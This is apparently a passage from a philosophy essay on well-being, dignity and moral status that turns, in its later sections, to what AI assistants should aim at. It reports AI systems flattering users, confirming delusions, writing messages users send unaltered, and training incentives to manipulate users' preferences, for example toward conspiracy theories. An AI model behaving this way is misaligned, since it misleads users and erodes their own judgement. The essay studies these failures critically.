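Velleman admits that he has not fully justified his assumption that the value we respond to when we care about someone is the same value that Kant thought we should respect. The assumption is important because we can also care about a dog for its own sake, and Kant did not think that dogs have dignity. Darwall's account seems to give importance to any creature we have reason to care about, so it covers many more creatures than Kant's does.

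Velleman also argues that we cannot weigh a person's good against her worth, since her good matters only because of her worth, as a means matters only because of its end. He infers that it is wrong to end one's life merely because it is no longer worth living, though he allows that death may be justified when unbearable pain has left someone unable to choose any goal but relief. This seems too strict. If we want a woman's agony to stop because we care about her, our reason is her worth, and it is not obvious why the same worth should make it wrong for her to escape by dying.

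Theunissen reverses this explanation. She holds that anything valuable is so because it can be good for something or someone, and that people are valuable because they can be good for themselves. They can have ends of their own, and so can live lives that are good for them. Velleman would ask why it matters that someone can be good for herself unless she already matters. But surely part of what distinguishes Ayesha from her car is that her life can go well or badly for her, while the car doesn't care about anything. Perhaps neither the person's value nor the value of her good is more basic than the other.

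### The sadist and the grass-counter again

On Korsgaard's view, a sadist's wish matters only because he is a human being, and his victim is one too. *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard’s approach to ethics* quotes her criticism of people who give their own reasons special weight, as if those reasons mattered because they were theirs and not because they were a human being's. Korsgaard also compares using force on someone to taking away her vote, and compares deception or coercion to tampering with her ballot.

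So the sadist's wish gives him no claim against his victim. A larger crowd in the arena wouldn't change this, and neither would a crowd that felt no malice and only wanted excitement. A Kantian therefore doesn't need a special rule to exclude cruel preferences, or to deny that cruelty can benefit the cruel. But she may have little to say about Smart's deluded sadist, who lives alone in his universe and has nobody to respect but himself.

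The grass-counter matters as much as anyone else because his worth does not depend on what he wants, just as a citizen who votes for a ridiculous candidate still has one vote. Kant thought that people owe it to themselves to develop their talents, which Korsgaard compares to keeping well informed before an election. A man who could do important mathematics but spends his days counting blades of grass may therefore be neglecting a duty to himself. That would be a criticism of how he lives, but other people would still have just as much reason to help him when he is in trouble.

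The idea that persons have worth also helps with the case of people who have learned to want little. Velleman thinks we should generally defer to a person's judgement about what is good for her, partly because her liking something can help make it good for her. But he thinks her opinion of her own worth carries no more weight than anyone else's. So if a woman believes girls deserve less schooling than boys, we can say she is wrong without first settling whether school would make her own life go better. Velleman similarly thinks people have no right to sell themselves into slavery, and his reason is not that they would get a bad bargain.

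But respecting people is not enough to know what would benefit them. Suppose we care about the grass-counter and want to give him something for his own sake. A hedonist would look for something he will enjoy, an actual-desire theorist would give him another lawn, and a list theorist might try to find him a friend. All three can accept Darwall's definition. They disagree about what it is rational to want for the man's sake, which the definition does not settle. Similarly, a doctor with one dose of a drug could believe in dignity and still not know which of two patients would gain more from it.

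Darwall's definition also conflicts with one of Heathwood's replies. Heathwood said that parents can want their daughter to be honest, and want it for her sake, without believing that honesty will make her better off. On Darwall's account, if it is rational to want this for her sake, it is good for her. Heathwood may have misdescribed the parents. But a mother may hope, for her son's sake, that he won't betray his friends to save his life, and it is strange to say that she must therefore think loyalty would leave him better off. This suggests that we can want more for people we care about than their well-being.

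### Those who cannot choose

If people have dignity because they can choose rationally, newborn babies and adults with very severe cognitive disabilities seem to have none. Korsgaard's *A Kantian Case for Animal Rights* (2012) discusses a passage in which Kant wrote that beings without reason have only relative worth, as things. *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Duties to Animals* (2014) argues that Kant's Formula of Humanity, as philosophers usually interpret it, gives even ordinary adults only an indirect moral status, although Kant says that human beings are ends in themselves. To solve this problem, the paper extends moral concern to all animals that can feel.

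One way to include every human being is to distinguish having a rational nature from being able to use it. Lee (2017) argues that anything with a rational nature has basic rights. A baby can't reason yet, and a severely disabled woman may never be able to, but both belong to a kind of being whose nature is rational. This view protects all human beings and leaves out pigs. But Korsgaard's argument doesn't support it, because that argument depends on what people commit themselves to when they choose. If someone will never choose anything, we need a different explanation of why the abilities typical of her kind give her the same standing.

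Dementia raises the problem within a single life. Velleman thinks that death can sometimes be justified because a person is irretrievably losing her dignity. Hershenov (2016) objects that once an illness has destroyed most of a patient's rationality, little of the value that rested on it remains for an earlier death to protect. *The Dignity of Human Life* treats dignity as something that does not rise and fall as well-being does. It argues that we condemn degrading treatment of people with dementia, which makes sense only if they still have dignity. Letting surgeons practise amputations on a woman's living, unconscious body would be an indignity even if she had agreed to it in advance. Many people will agree, but then they cannot hold that her dignity depends on her present ability to choose.

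Korsgaard gives a more promising answer, which also covers animals. When Peter chooses, he claims the right to decide what is worth pursuing, which only a rational being can do. He also assumes that his natural good, including food, comfort and freedom from pain, is worth pursuing. These things are good for other animals too, so his rationality is not what makes them good for him. In pursuing them, he treats himself as important simply because things can be good or bad for him. Only rational beings can claim importance on this basis, but the claim also covers babies and pigs, since things can be good or bad for them too.

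Korsgaard denies that this makes animals second-rate. Mill thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a pig satisfied, and she asks for whom it would be better. A pig that cannot appreciate poetry is missing nothing that would be good for it, just as we miss nothing by not sharing pigs' love of rooting in straw.

This makes rational choice less important than it was at the start of the argument. Peter has duties and a pig has none because only Peter can reason, but he has duties to any creature that has a good of its own.

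### Worth that comes from God

Religious accounts can avoid basing human worth on any ability. Robert Adams, who also held that a good life consists in enjoying what is excellent, identified goodness itself with God. He thought other things are good by resembling God, and persons are sacred because they bear God's image. On this view, torturing someone violates something holy, whatever her abilities and however little she values herself.

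A believer still has to say how people resemble God. If the resemblance is the power to reason, babies are as much of a problem as they were for Kant. Many believers would say instead that God loves each person, and that this love is not a reward for ability. We can then ask whether God loves people because they have worth, or whether they have worth because God loves them. The second answer makes worth depend on an attitude after all, though the attitude is God's rather than the person's own.

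Perry (2007) gives a religious basis for human rights and explains why someone might doubt that there is a plausible secular one. Velleman thinks there is. He calls dignity a secular counterpart to the sanctity of human life, and he believes our values are incoherent without such a counterpart.

### Starting from interests

Others think we can protect babies, disabled people and animals more simply by starting from interests. Singer's principle of equal consideration requires us to give the same weight to the same interest, whoever has it. Pain of the same intensity and duration counts equally whether a professor, a baby or a pig feels it. They don't have to be able to reason for their pain to count, and nobody has to determine whether they have worth.

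Rachels defends a similar starting point. He argues that how severe pain feels to a person gives her evidence that it is bad. Nobody else can share this evidence, but everyone has some of their own. Babies and animals have some too, although they can't recognise it as evidence.

Velleman would ask why a pain should matter if the person who feels it doesn't. His own example of self-hatred suggests an answer. A woman who hates herself may not care whether anyone publishes her novel, but if she burns her hand, she will probably still find the pain bad. Her pain seems to matter even if she doesn't already believe that she matters. It is less clear that her frustrated desires do. If she really did not matter, it would be hard to say why anyone should care that she never got what she wanted.

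Equal consideration counts everyone's interests, but the interests of a large enough crowd can still outweigh those of the prisoner in the arena. The course notes *Jamieson (pp. 116-20) on Regan’s Rights Theory* report the complaint of Tom Regan (not the Donald Regan who doubted his own worth) that Singer's principle gives moral importance to interests and not to the individuals who have them. Someone who starts from interests can add a constraint against sacrificing one individual to benefit others. But the constraint protects the prisoner even when more interests are on the other side, and it is hard to explain why it should unless he himself matters, and not only his interests.

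## What should an AI that serves people aim at?

Anyone who builds an AI system to help people has to decide what counts as helping them. For most of the past decade, the usual answer was to give people what they prefer. A philosopher with a mistaken theory of well-being may do little damage, but a system that a billion people use can repeat the mistake in every conversation.

### Preferences as the objective

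The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known statement of this idea in *Human Compatible* (2019). He wanted to replace machines that pursue a fixed goal, such as getting people to click on things, with machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences. The machine starts out uncertain about those preferences and learns about them from people's behaviour.

The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to defer to people, as an example in Quanta Magazine shows. A robot called Robbie could book an expensive hotel room for Harriet. By Robbie's estimate, the room is worth somewhere between −40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10, while doing nothing is worth 0. If Robbie asks first, Harriet will accept only if the room is worth more than 0 to her. If every value in the range is equally likely, there is a 60% chance that she accepts, and the room is then worth 30 on average.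 Asking is therefore worth

0.6 × 30 = +18,

which is better than booking the room without asking. Nobody has to decide whether Harriet ought to want the room, just as Harsanyi thought nobody had to decide whether Peter ought to prefer history.

Russell uses "preferences" to mean what a person would choose if she could watch films of two possible future lives and pick between them, not her passing wants. Harriet can therefore be wrong about what she prefers. For example, she may refuse to try durian, a pungent fruit, although she would love it. This brings Russell close to an informed-desire theory about whole lives.

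Developers needed something easier to measure. Researchers described a method in 2017 that relies on people's ratings, and by 2022 they were using it to turn language models into assistants. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they like better. A second model, called a preference model, learns to score answers so that the ones people choose get higher scores. In the usual formula, the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

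1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

A lead of one point means that about 73% of choices should favour A, and a lead of two points means about 88%. The developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers get higher scores.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls the thinking behind such methods "preferentist" because it treats preferences as an adequate representation of human values. Developers now often write down principles for a model and generate training examples from them, though human feedback still plays a central role (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, *Who's in Charge?*, 2026). AI models also do some of the judging that people used to do. The underlying idea has changed less than the training methods. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI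 with human values. Most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute.

Learning from ratings is a crude way to apply desire theory. Heathwood's theory counts intrinsic desires, weighted by their strength, over a whole life. A rating records only which of two replies someone liked better at the time. The thirsty man at the polluted river would have rated his drink highly for the first hour. So bad results from training on ratings would not refute desire theory, since they may only show that ratings are a poor guide to what people want.

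### Sadism, envy and caring

Russell writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that technologies should respond to human values and needs, "whatever they are". Some people want to hurt others, so he needs a way to deal with cruel preferences.

His model has two people, Alice and Bob. Each has an intrinsic well-being, which depends on such things as warmth, food and safety, and each may also care about the other. Write *a* and *b* for their levels of intrinsic well-being, *C* for how much Alice cares about Bob, and *D* for how much Bob cares about Alice. Then

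Alice's utility = *a* + *Cb*,

Bob's utility = *b* + *Da*.

A robot that serves both of them tries to make the sum as large as possible, and the sum comes to

(1 + *D*)*a* + (1 + *C*)*b*.

Bob's well-being therefore counts for more if Alice cares about him. If Bob's concern for Alice is 0.5 and she is indifferent to him, her well-being has a weight of 1.5 and his a weight of 1, so he will probably end up with less. Russell admits that this can look grossly unfair to Bob, who gets less only because he is nicer. But Bob would not want the robot to change the outcome, and it seems natural if Alice is his newborn daughter.

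Hatred has the opposite effect. If Alice's factor is −0.5, Bob's well-being counts half as much as it would if she were indifferent. If her factor is −1.5, the weight of his well-being is −0.5, and the robot would try to make him worse off. Many people who each dislike someone slightly can have the same effect. If 50,000 spectators in the arena each have a factor of −0.001 towards the prisoner, his weight is 1 − 50 = −49.

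Following Harsanyi, Russell suggests giving no weight to malicious preferences, which he calls "negative altruism." This restores the prisoner's weight to 1 but, like Harsanyi's exclusion, does not protect him from spectators who only want excitement. It also leaves the positive factors in place, so a woman with twenty friends who each care about her at 0.1 has a weight of 3, while a recluse whom nobody cares about has a weight of 1. Dworkin objected that external preferences let other people's attitudes decide how much someone counts, and affection does this as much as malice.

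Russell thinks negative altruism comes more often from envy and pride than from sadism. The economist Jeffrey Sachs told him about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his animals and one of his children in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost a wife and all his children.

Envy is hard to separate from indifference. Suppose Alice cares about Bob, but also loses *E* for every unit by which he is better off than she is. (When she is ahead of him, the same term represents her pride.) Her utility is then

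*a* + *Cb* − *E*(*b* − *a*) = (1 + *E*)*a* + (*C* − *E*)*b*.

If *C* is 0.5 and *E* is 0.25, this comes to 1.25*a* + 0.25*b*. An Alice who feels no envy and whose care for Bob is only 0.2 would make the same choices, because 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.2. A robot that learns from behaviour cannot tell the two Alices apart. If it deletes only negative numbers, the envy will remain, because there are none here. If it tries to remove the envy itself, it has to guess how much there is.

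An AI that ignored preferences based on envy and pride would also ignore much of what people ordinarily want. An Olympic medal is worth having partly because other people didn't win it, and Russell says the same of some cars, houses, incomes and accents. Helping a runner win a race also means helping to make the other runners lose. Russell's 2019 slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, list "sadism, pride/envy" together as preferences to set to zero. He is more hesitant in his book, where he says that pride and envy may be essential to self-esteem and that we should consider the consequences very carefully before ignoring them.

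His hesitation seems right, and it shows a limit of the model. A factor of −0.3 could belong to a torturer or a tennis player. Someone has to decide that wanting to win at tennis is acceptable and wanting to cause pain is not. Russell told Quanta Magazine his gut feeling was that programmers could give harmful preferences less weight. If they do, they will rely on their own judgement about which preferences are harmful.

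### Making people easier to satisfy

The grass-counter is a much easier case for a machine that satisfies people's preferences, since few people would object if it found him more lawns. A machine that could turn other people into grass-counters is more worrying, because it might satisfy preferences better by doing so.

Russell argues that a machine can satisfy people more fully by changing what they want. His example is social media systems that choose posts to maximise clicks. Such a system gets more clicks if its users become more predictable, and he thinks people with extreme political views are more predictable. No engineer has to intend for the system to make users' views more extreme, since training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

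Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how the incentive arises. A system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He dislikes them at first, so the first exposure scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each exposure scores +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, then after *n* steps the total from exposing him every time is

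−100 + 100(*n* − 1) = 100(*n* − 2).

Over ten steps this comes to +800. A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him whenever it has more than two steps, even though he would have objected beforehand. This is the same problem as in Parfit's example of the addictive drug, except that a training process could find this strategy without anyone looking for it.

A designer could instead judge everything by the preferences a person has at the start. That would protect Bob, but it would also preserve any flaws he started with. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of Charlie, who at first approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would have questioned them later.

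Judging an AI by the preferences a person ends up with is no better. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If the assistant is trained for her future satisfaction, it may soothe her worries about her health because that works better than encouraging her to eat vegetables. She ends up eating fast food and is truly satisfied, but the earlier Alice would have been horrified. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences count and find that each either permits influence that people would not want or is so cautious that in many situations the only acceptable choice is to do nothing.

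They also observe that the same numbers can describe an influence we would welcome. Suppose Bob hates the thought of running, his first run scores −100, and he enjoys every later run at +100. Most people would be glad somebody got him started. Since his preferences follow the same pattern in both stories, something else must explain why we approve of only one. A hedonist can say that conspiracy theories will make him miserable in the long run, and a list theorist can say that running gives him health while conspiracy theories cost him knowledge. A desire theorist could look for a difference in Bob's other desires, such as a desire not to believe falsehoods, but thorough enough influence might remove those too.

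Russell suggests that machines should learn people's preferences about how their preferences change. Many people would be happy for years of travel, or long arguments with thoughtful friends, to change what they want. They don't need to know in advance what they will want, as long as they approve of the process. Few would approve of having their desires changed by a blow to the head. This is a good explanation of why Bob could complain about the conspiracy theories, if he would never have agreed to have his mind changed that way.

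It helps less with people whose circumstances have already shaped their views about change. A woman who learned as a girl that questioning her elders is shameful may disapprove of discussions that would widen her choices. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Russell himself has asked whether AI systems should respect preferences that other people have manipulated for their own benefit. If they should not, designers need a way to recognise manipulation, which is hard to do, as adaptive preferences show.

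### When people like answers that don't serve them

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it a few days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Users who tried the new version before its release had seemed to like it.

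Controlled experiments have since measured what flattery does to people who ask for advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compares people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot, which tended to take their side, and people who used one that did not. After adjustment for such things as sex and attitude to AI, the sycophantic chatbot changed people's average ratings as follows:

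| What people rated | Effect of sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Whether they were in the right | +1.08 |
| How likely they were to repair the relationship | −0.53 |
| The quality of the answers | +0.38 |
| How likely they were to use the chatbot again | +0.51 |

They also trusted it about 0.3 points more, both to perform well and to be moral. The effect on people's belief that they were right was larger among those who already thought well of AI.

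Some of these people probably were in the right, and it may have been good for them to hear it. But a chatbot that takes everyone's side also encourages those who were in the wrong, and they liked its answers too. If developers train a model on such ratings, they reward it for making people surer of themselves whether or not they should be. The ratings also leave out the friend or relative on the other side of the quarrel, who may now never get an apology.

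Sharma and colleagues looked for related effects in ordinary use. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The team used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with the company's assistant, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They searched for conversations that could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really her own, or act in ways that did not fit her values. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief that neighbours or secret agents were persecuting him. In others, it called a partner "toxic" or wrote romantic messages that the user apparently sent word for word.

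The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But at 100 million conversations a day, that would still mean 76,000 cases. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

The researchers then applied the same classification to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. The pattern was different where there were signs that the harm had actually happened:

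| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Risk of false beliefs, borrowed judgements or unsuitable actions | Above average |
| User has adopted a false belief | Above average |
| User has acted against her own values | Well below average |

People who sent a message Claude wrote for them sometimes came back and said things like "it wasn't me". They knew something had gone wrong, while people who had adopted a false belief usually didn't know.

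This contrast is evidence against ratings but not against informed-desire theory. People were displeased once they saw what had happened, and an informed-desire theorist would expect the deceived users to be displeased too if they learned the truth. If someone is contentedly deceived and never finds out, a hedonist, by contrast, could object only that such beliefs tend to end in misery, as they did for users who lost money or ended relationships because of them.

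The ratings are limited evidence. Each applied to a whole conversation, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. The classification also assumes that it is good for people to see the world accurately and act on their own values. The researchers acknowledge that some people may want to defer. A user who asks whether to shower or eat first seems to be in trouble, but the woman who joined a religious order also let someone else make her decisions, and it is not obvious that she was worse off.

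Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model would correct the problem. They chose 360 prompts likely to draw out harmful answers of this kind, generated 32 answers to each, and had a model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers pick the best. Giving the model more answers to choose from did not much change how often it picked a harmful one. Unlike users, who apparently liked such answers, the preference model did not favour them, but it did not reliably reject them either.

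### Other targets

If ratings are a poor target, designers have several alternatives, the main ones of which the philosopher Iason Gabriel set out in a 2020 paper on AI and values. An AI system could follow a person's instructions, do what she intends, satisfy the preferences her behaviour reveals, satisfy the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, promote her well-being, or act on moral values.

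Aiming at informed preferences seems to suit the flattered users, most of whom would presumably want to know if they were in the wrong. An assistant that has read years of someone's messages may guess better than a philosopher could what she would want with more information. But nobody can check the guess, because the informed version of her does not exist. If the guess is wrong, the system can use "you would want this if you knew more" as a reason to ignore what she says. The problem is smaller when she lacks only a little information, since the system can give it to her and let her choose.

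A system that aimed directly at well-being would not need to guess at such preferences, but its designers would have to choose a theory of well-being. If the theory counted only pleasure, the system might keep a user deceived because the deception made him happy. If the theory also counted knowledge as good in itself, the system would tell him the truth even if he never wanted to hear it. A system that aimed only at its user's well-being would help him even when that harmed other people.

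Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should aim instead to meet the standards that suit its role. A system with a narrow job should meet the standards of that job, and a general assistant should do what a good assistant would do. The people a system affects should negotiate and agree on its standards. We already hold professionals to the standards of their roles. A good tutor doesn't write a pupil's essay, even if the pupil would much prefer it, and she doesn't need a theory of well-being to know that she shouldn't.

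Roles also help with a problem in Russell's book, which he illustrates with Robbie, a robot that cares equally about everybody. Harriet comes home hungry and asks Robbie to make dinner, but Robbie is leaving to help people in Somalia, who need it more. Russell points out that nobody would buy such a robot, so it would never help anyone, and concludes that Robbie must have some loyalty to Harriet. A role can explain both why Harriet comes first and why her requests have limits, just as doctors put their own patients first but won't poison their patients' enemies. A role can also deal with the sadist without an estimate of how much he hates his victim, because the victim is one of the people who would have to agree to the role's standards.

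However, appealing to roles does not settle the disagreement about well-being. People can agree that a good assistant looks after the interests of the person she works for and still disagree about whether those interests include friends he doesn't want. Standards for tutors and doctors also took a long time to develop, and people have only a few years' experience with general-purpose AI assistants.

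Developers' published guidelines already combine several of these targets. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should not flatter users. They may object politely when a request conflicts with the user's long-term goals, but the user decides. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, the model should consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and encourage only the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. "Flourishing" sounds like objective-list theory, while "endorse on reflection" comes from informed-desire theory. The two standards give the same guidance in most conversations, but they conflict when someone endorses a narrow and lonely life on reflection.

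Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want flourishing to be an explicit technical target. They compare research on AI safety to twentieth-century psychology, which learned to diagnose illness long before it studied what makes life go well. Similarly, they argue, a system can pass every safety test and still do little for the people who use it. The research they draw on counts health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships as parts of flourishing. This looks very much like an objective list, but they also want flourishing to be "user-authored", so that people and communities decide for themselves what a system should help them become.

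Two requests show how these targets differ. A man who has treated his sister badly asks to be told he was right, and the grass-counter asks where to find new lawns.

| Target | Man who wronged his sister | Grass-counter |
|---|---|---|
| High ratings | Tell him he was right | Find lawns |
| Informed preferences | Tell him the truth, if he would want it on reflection | Find lawns |
| Well-being, with an objective list | Tell him the truth, for the sake of knowledge and friendship | Find lawns, and perhaps suggest company |
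| Standards of a good assistant | Tell him the truth tactfully | Find lawns |
| User-authored flourishing | Tell him the truth, unless he has chosen a system that only follows instructions | Find lawns, unless he has asked for help to change |

The targets differ much more in the case of the first man. This suggests that designers can often put off the question of trivial desires, but have to decide now how far to please people who want to hear something false.

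### Whose idea of a good life?

The main objection to any objective target is that developers would impose their own list of goods on many people. Parents who overvalue achievement affect their own children, but more than a billion people use AI systems every month, and a handful of companies train the most popular ones. If those companies undervalued religion or family life, their systems could push people in many countries away from both without anyone noticing. Terlazzo's complaint about a state that tells citizens they are wrong about their own lives seems to apply to companies too, and citizens can at least vote against a government.

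One answer is that preferences are not a neutral alternative. Developers who train on ratings still decide whose ratings to collect, what question to ask, and whether to ask it at once or a year later. A thumbs-up at the end of a conversation gives great weight to how people feel in the moment, which few users would choose as the measure of their lives. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks ratings avoid value judgements altogether, but choosing how to find out what people want is still different from deciding that they want the wrong things.

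Laukkonen and colleagues answer by distinguishing guidance that people consent to from guidance that technocrats impose on them. If a woman who wants to drink less asks an assistant to remind her of this when she plans an evening out, she is using it to pursue her own goals. Someone else can choose a system that just does what he says. Laukkonen and colleagues also want many institutions to share oversight of such systems, so that no single company or government decides what flourishing is.

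Letting users choose the goals answers most of the worry about paternalism, but a man who chooses nothing beyond his present habits gets no help with anything else. It also makes the target close to what Russell called preferences about how our preferences change. If the system instead encourages friendship and learning in people who haven't asked for it, the developers are again choosing the goals. Many people will also leave the settings as they found them, so in practice the developers will decide for them.

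Developers can make those default settings less controversial by focusing on truth. An assistant doesn't need a complete list of goods to refuse to confirm a delusion or to tell a man that he may owe his sister an apology. Hedonists, desire theorists and list theorists all have reason to want people to understand their own situation, though a hedonist will make exceptions for comforting illusions. This focus would prevent much of the harm that Sharma and colleagues found, but it wouldn't help a user who understands his situation and is still wasting his life.

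As with Harsanyi's alcoholic, an assistant can have a view about what is good for such a person without forcing it on him. It could tell the grass-counter once that he might enjoy some company, and then help him find lawns. A friend who did this would not be paternalistic. But the grass-counter's friends disagree with one another, so he can weigh their opinions. If a billion people hear the same opinion from the same assistant, even polite advice could gradually make their lives more alike.
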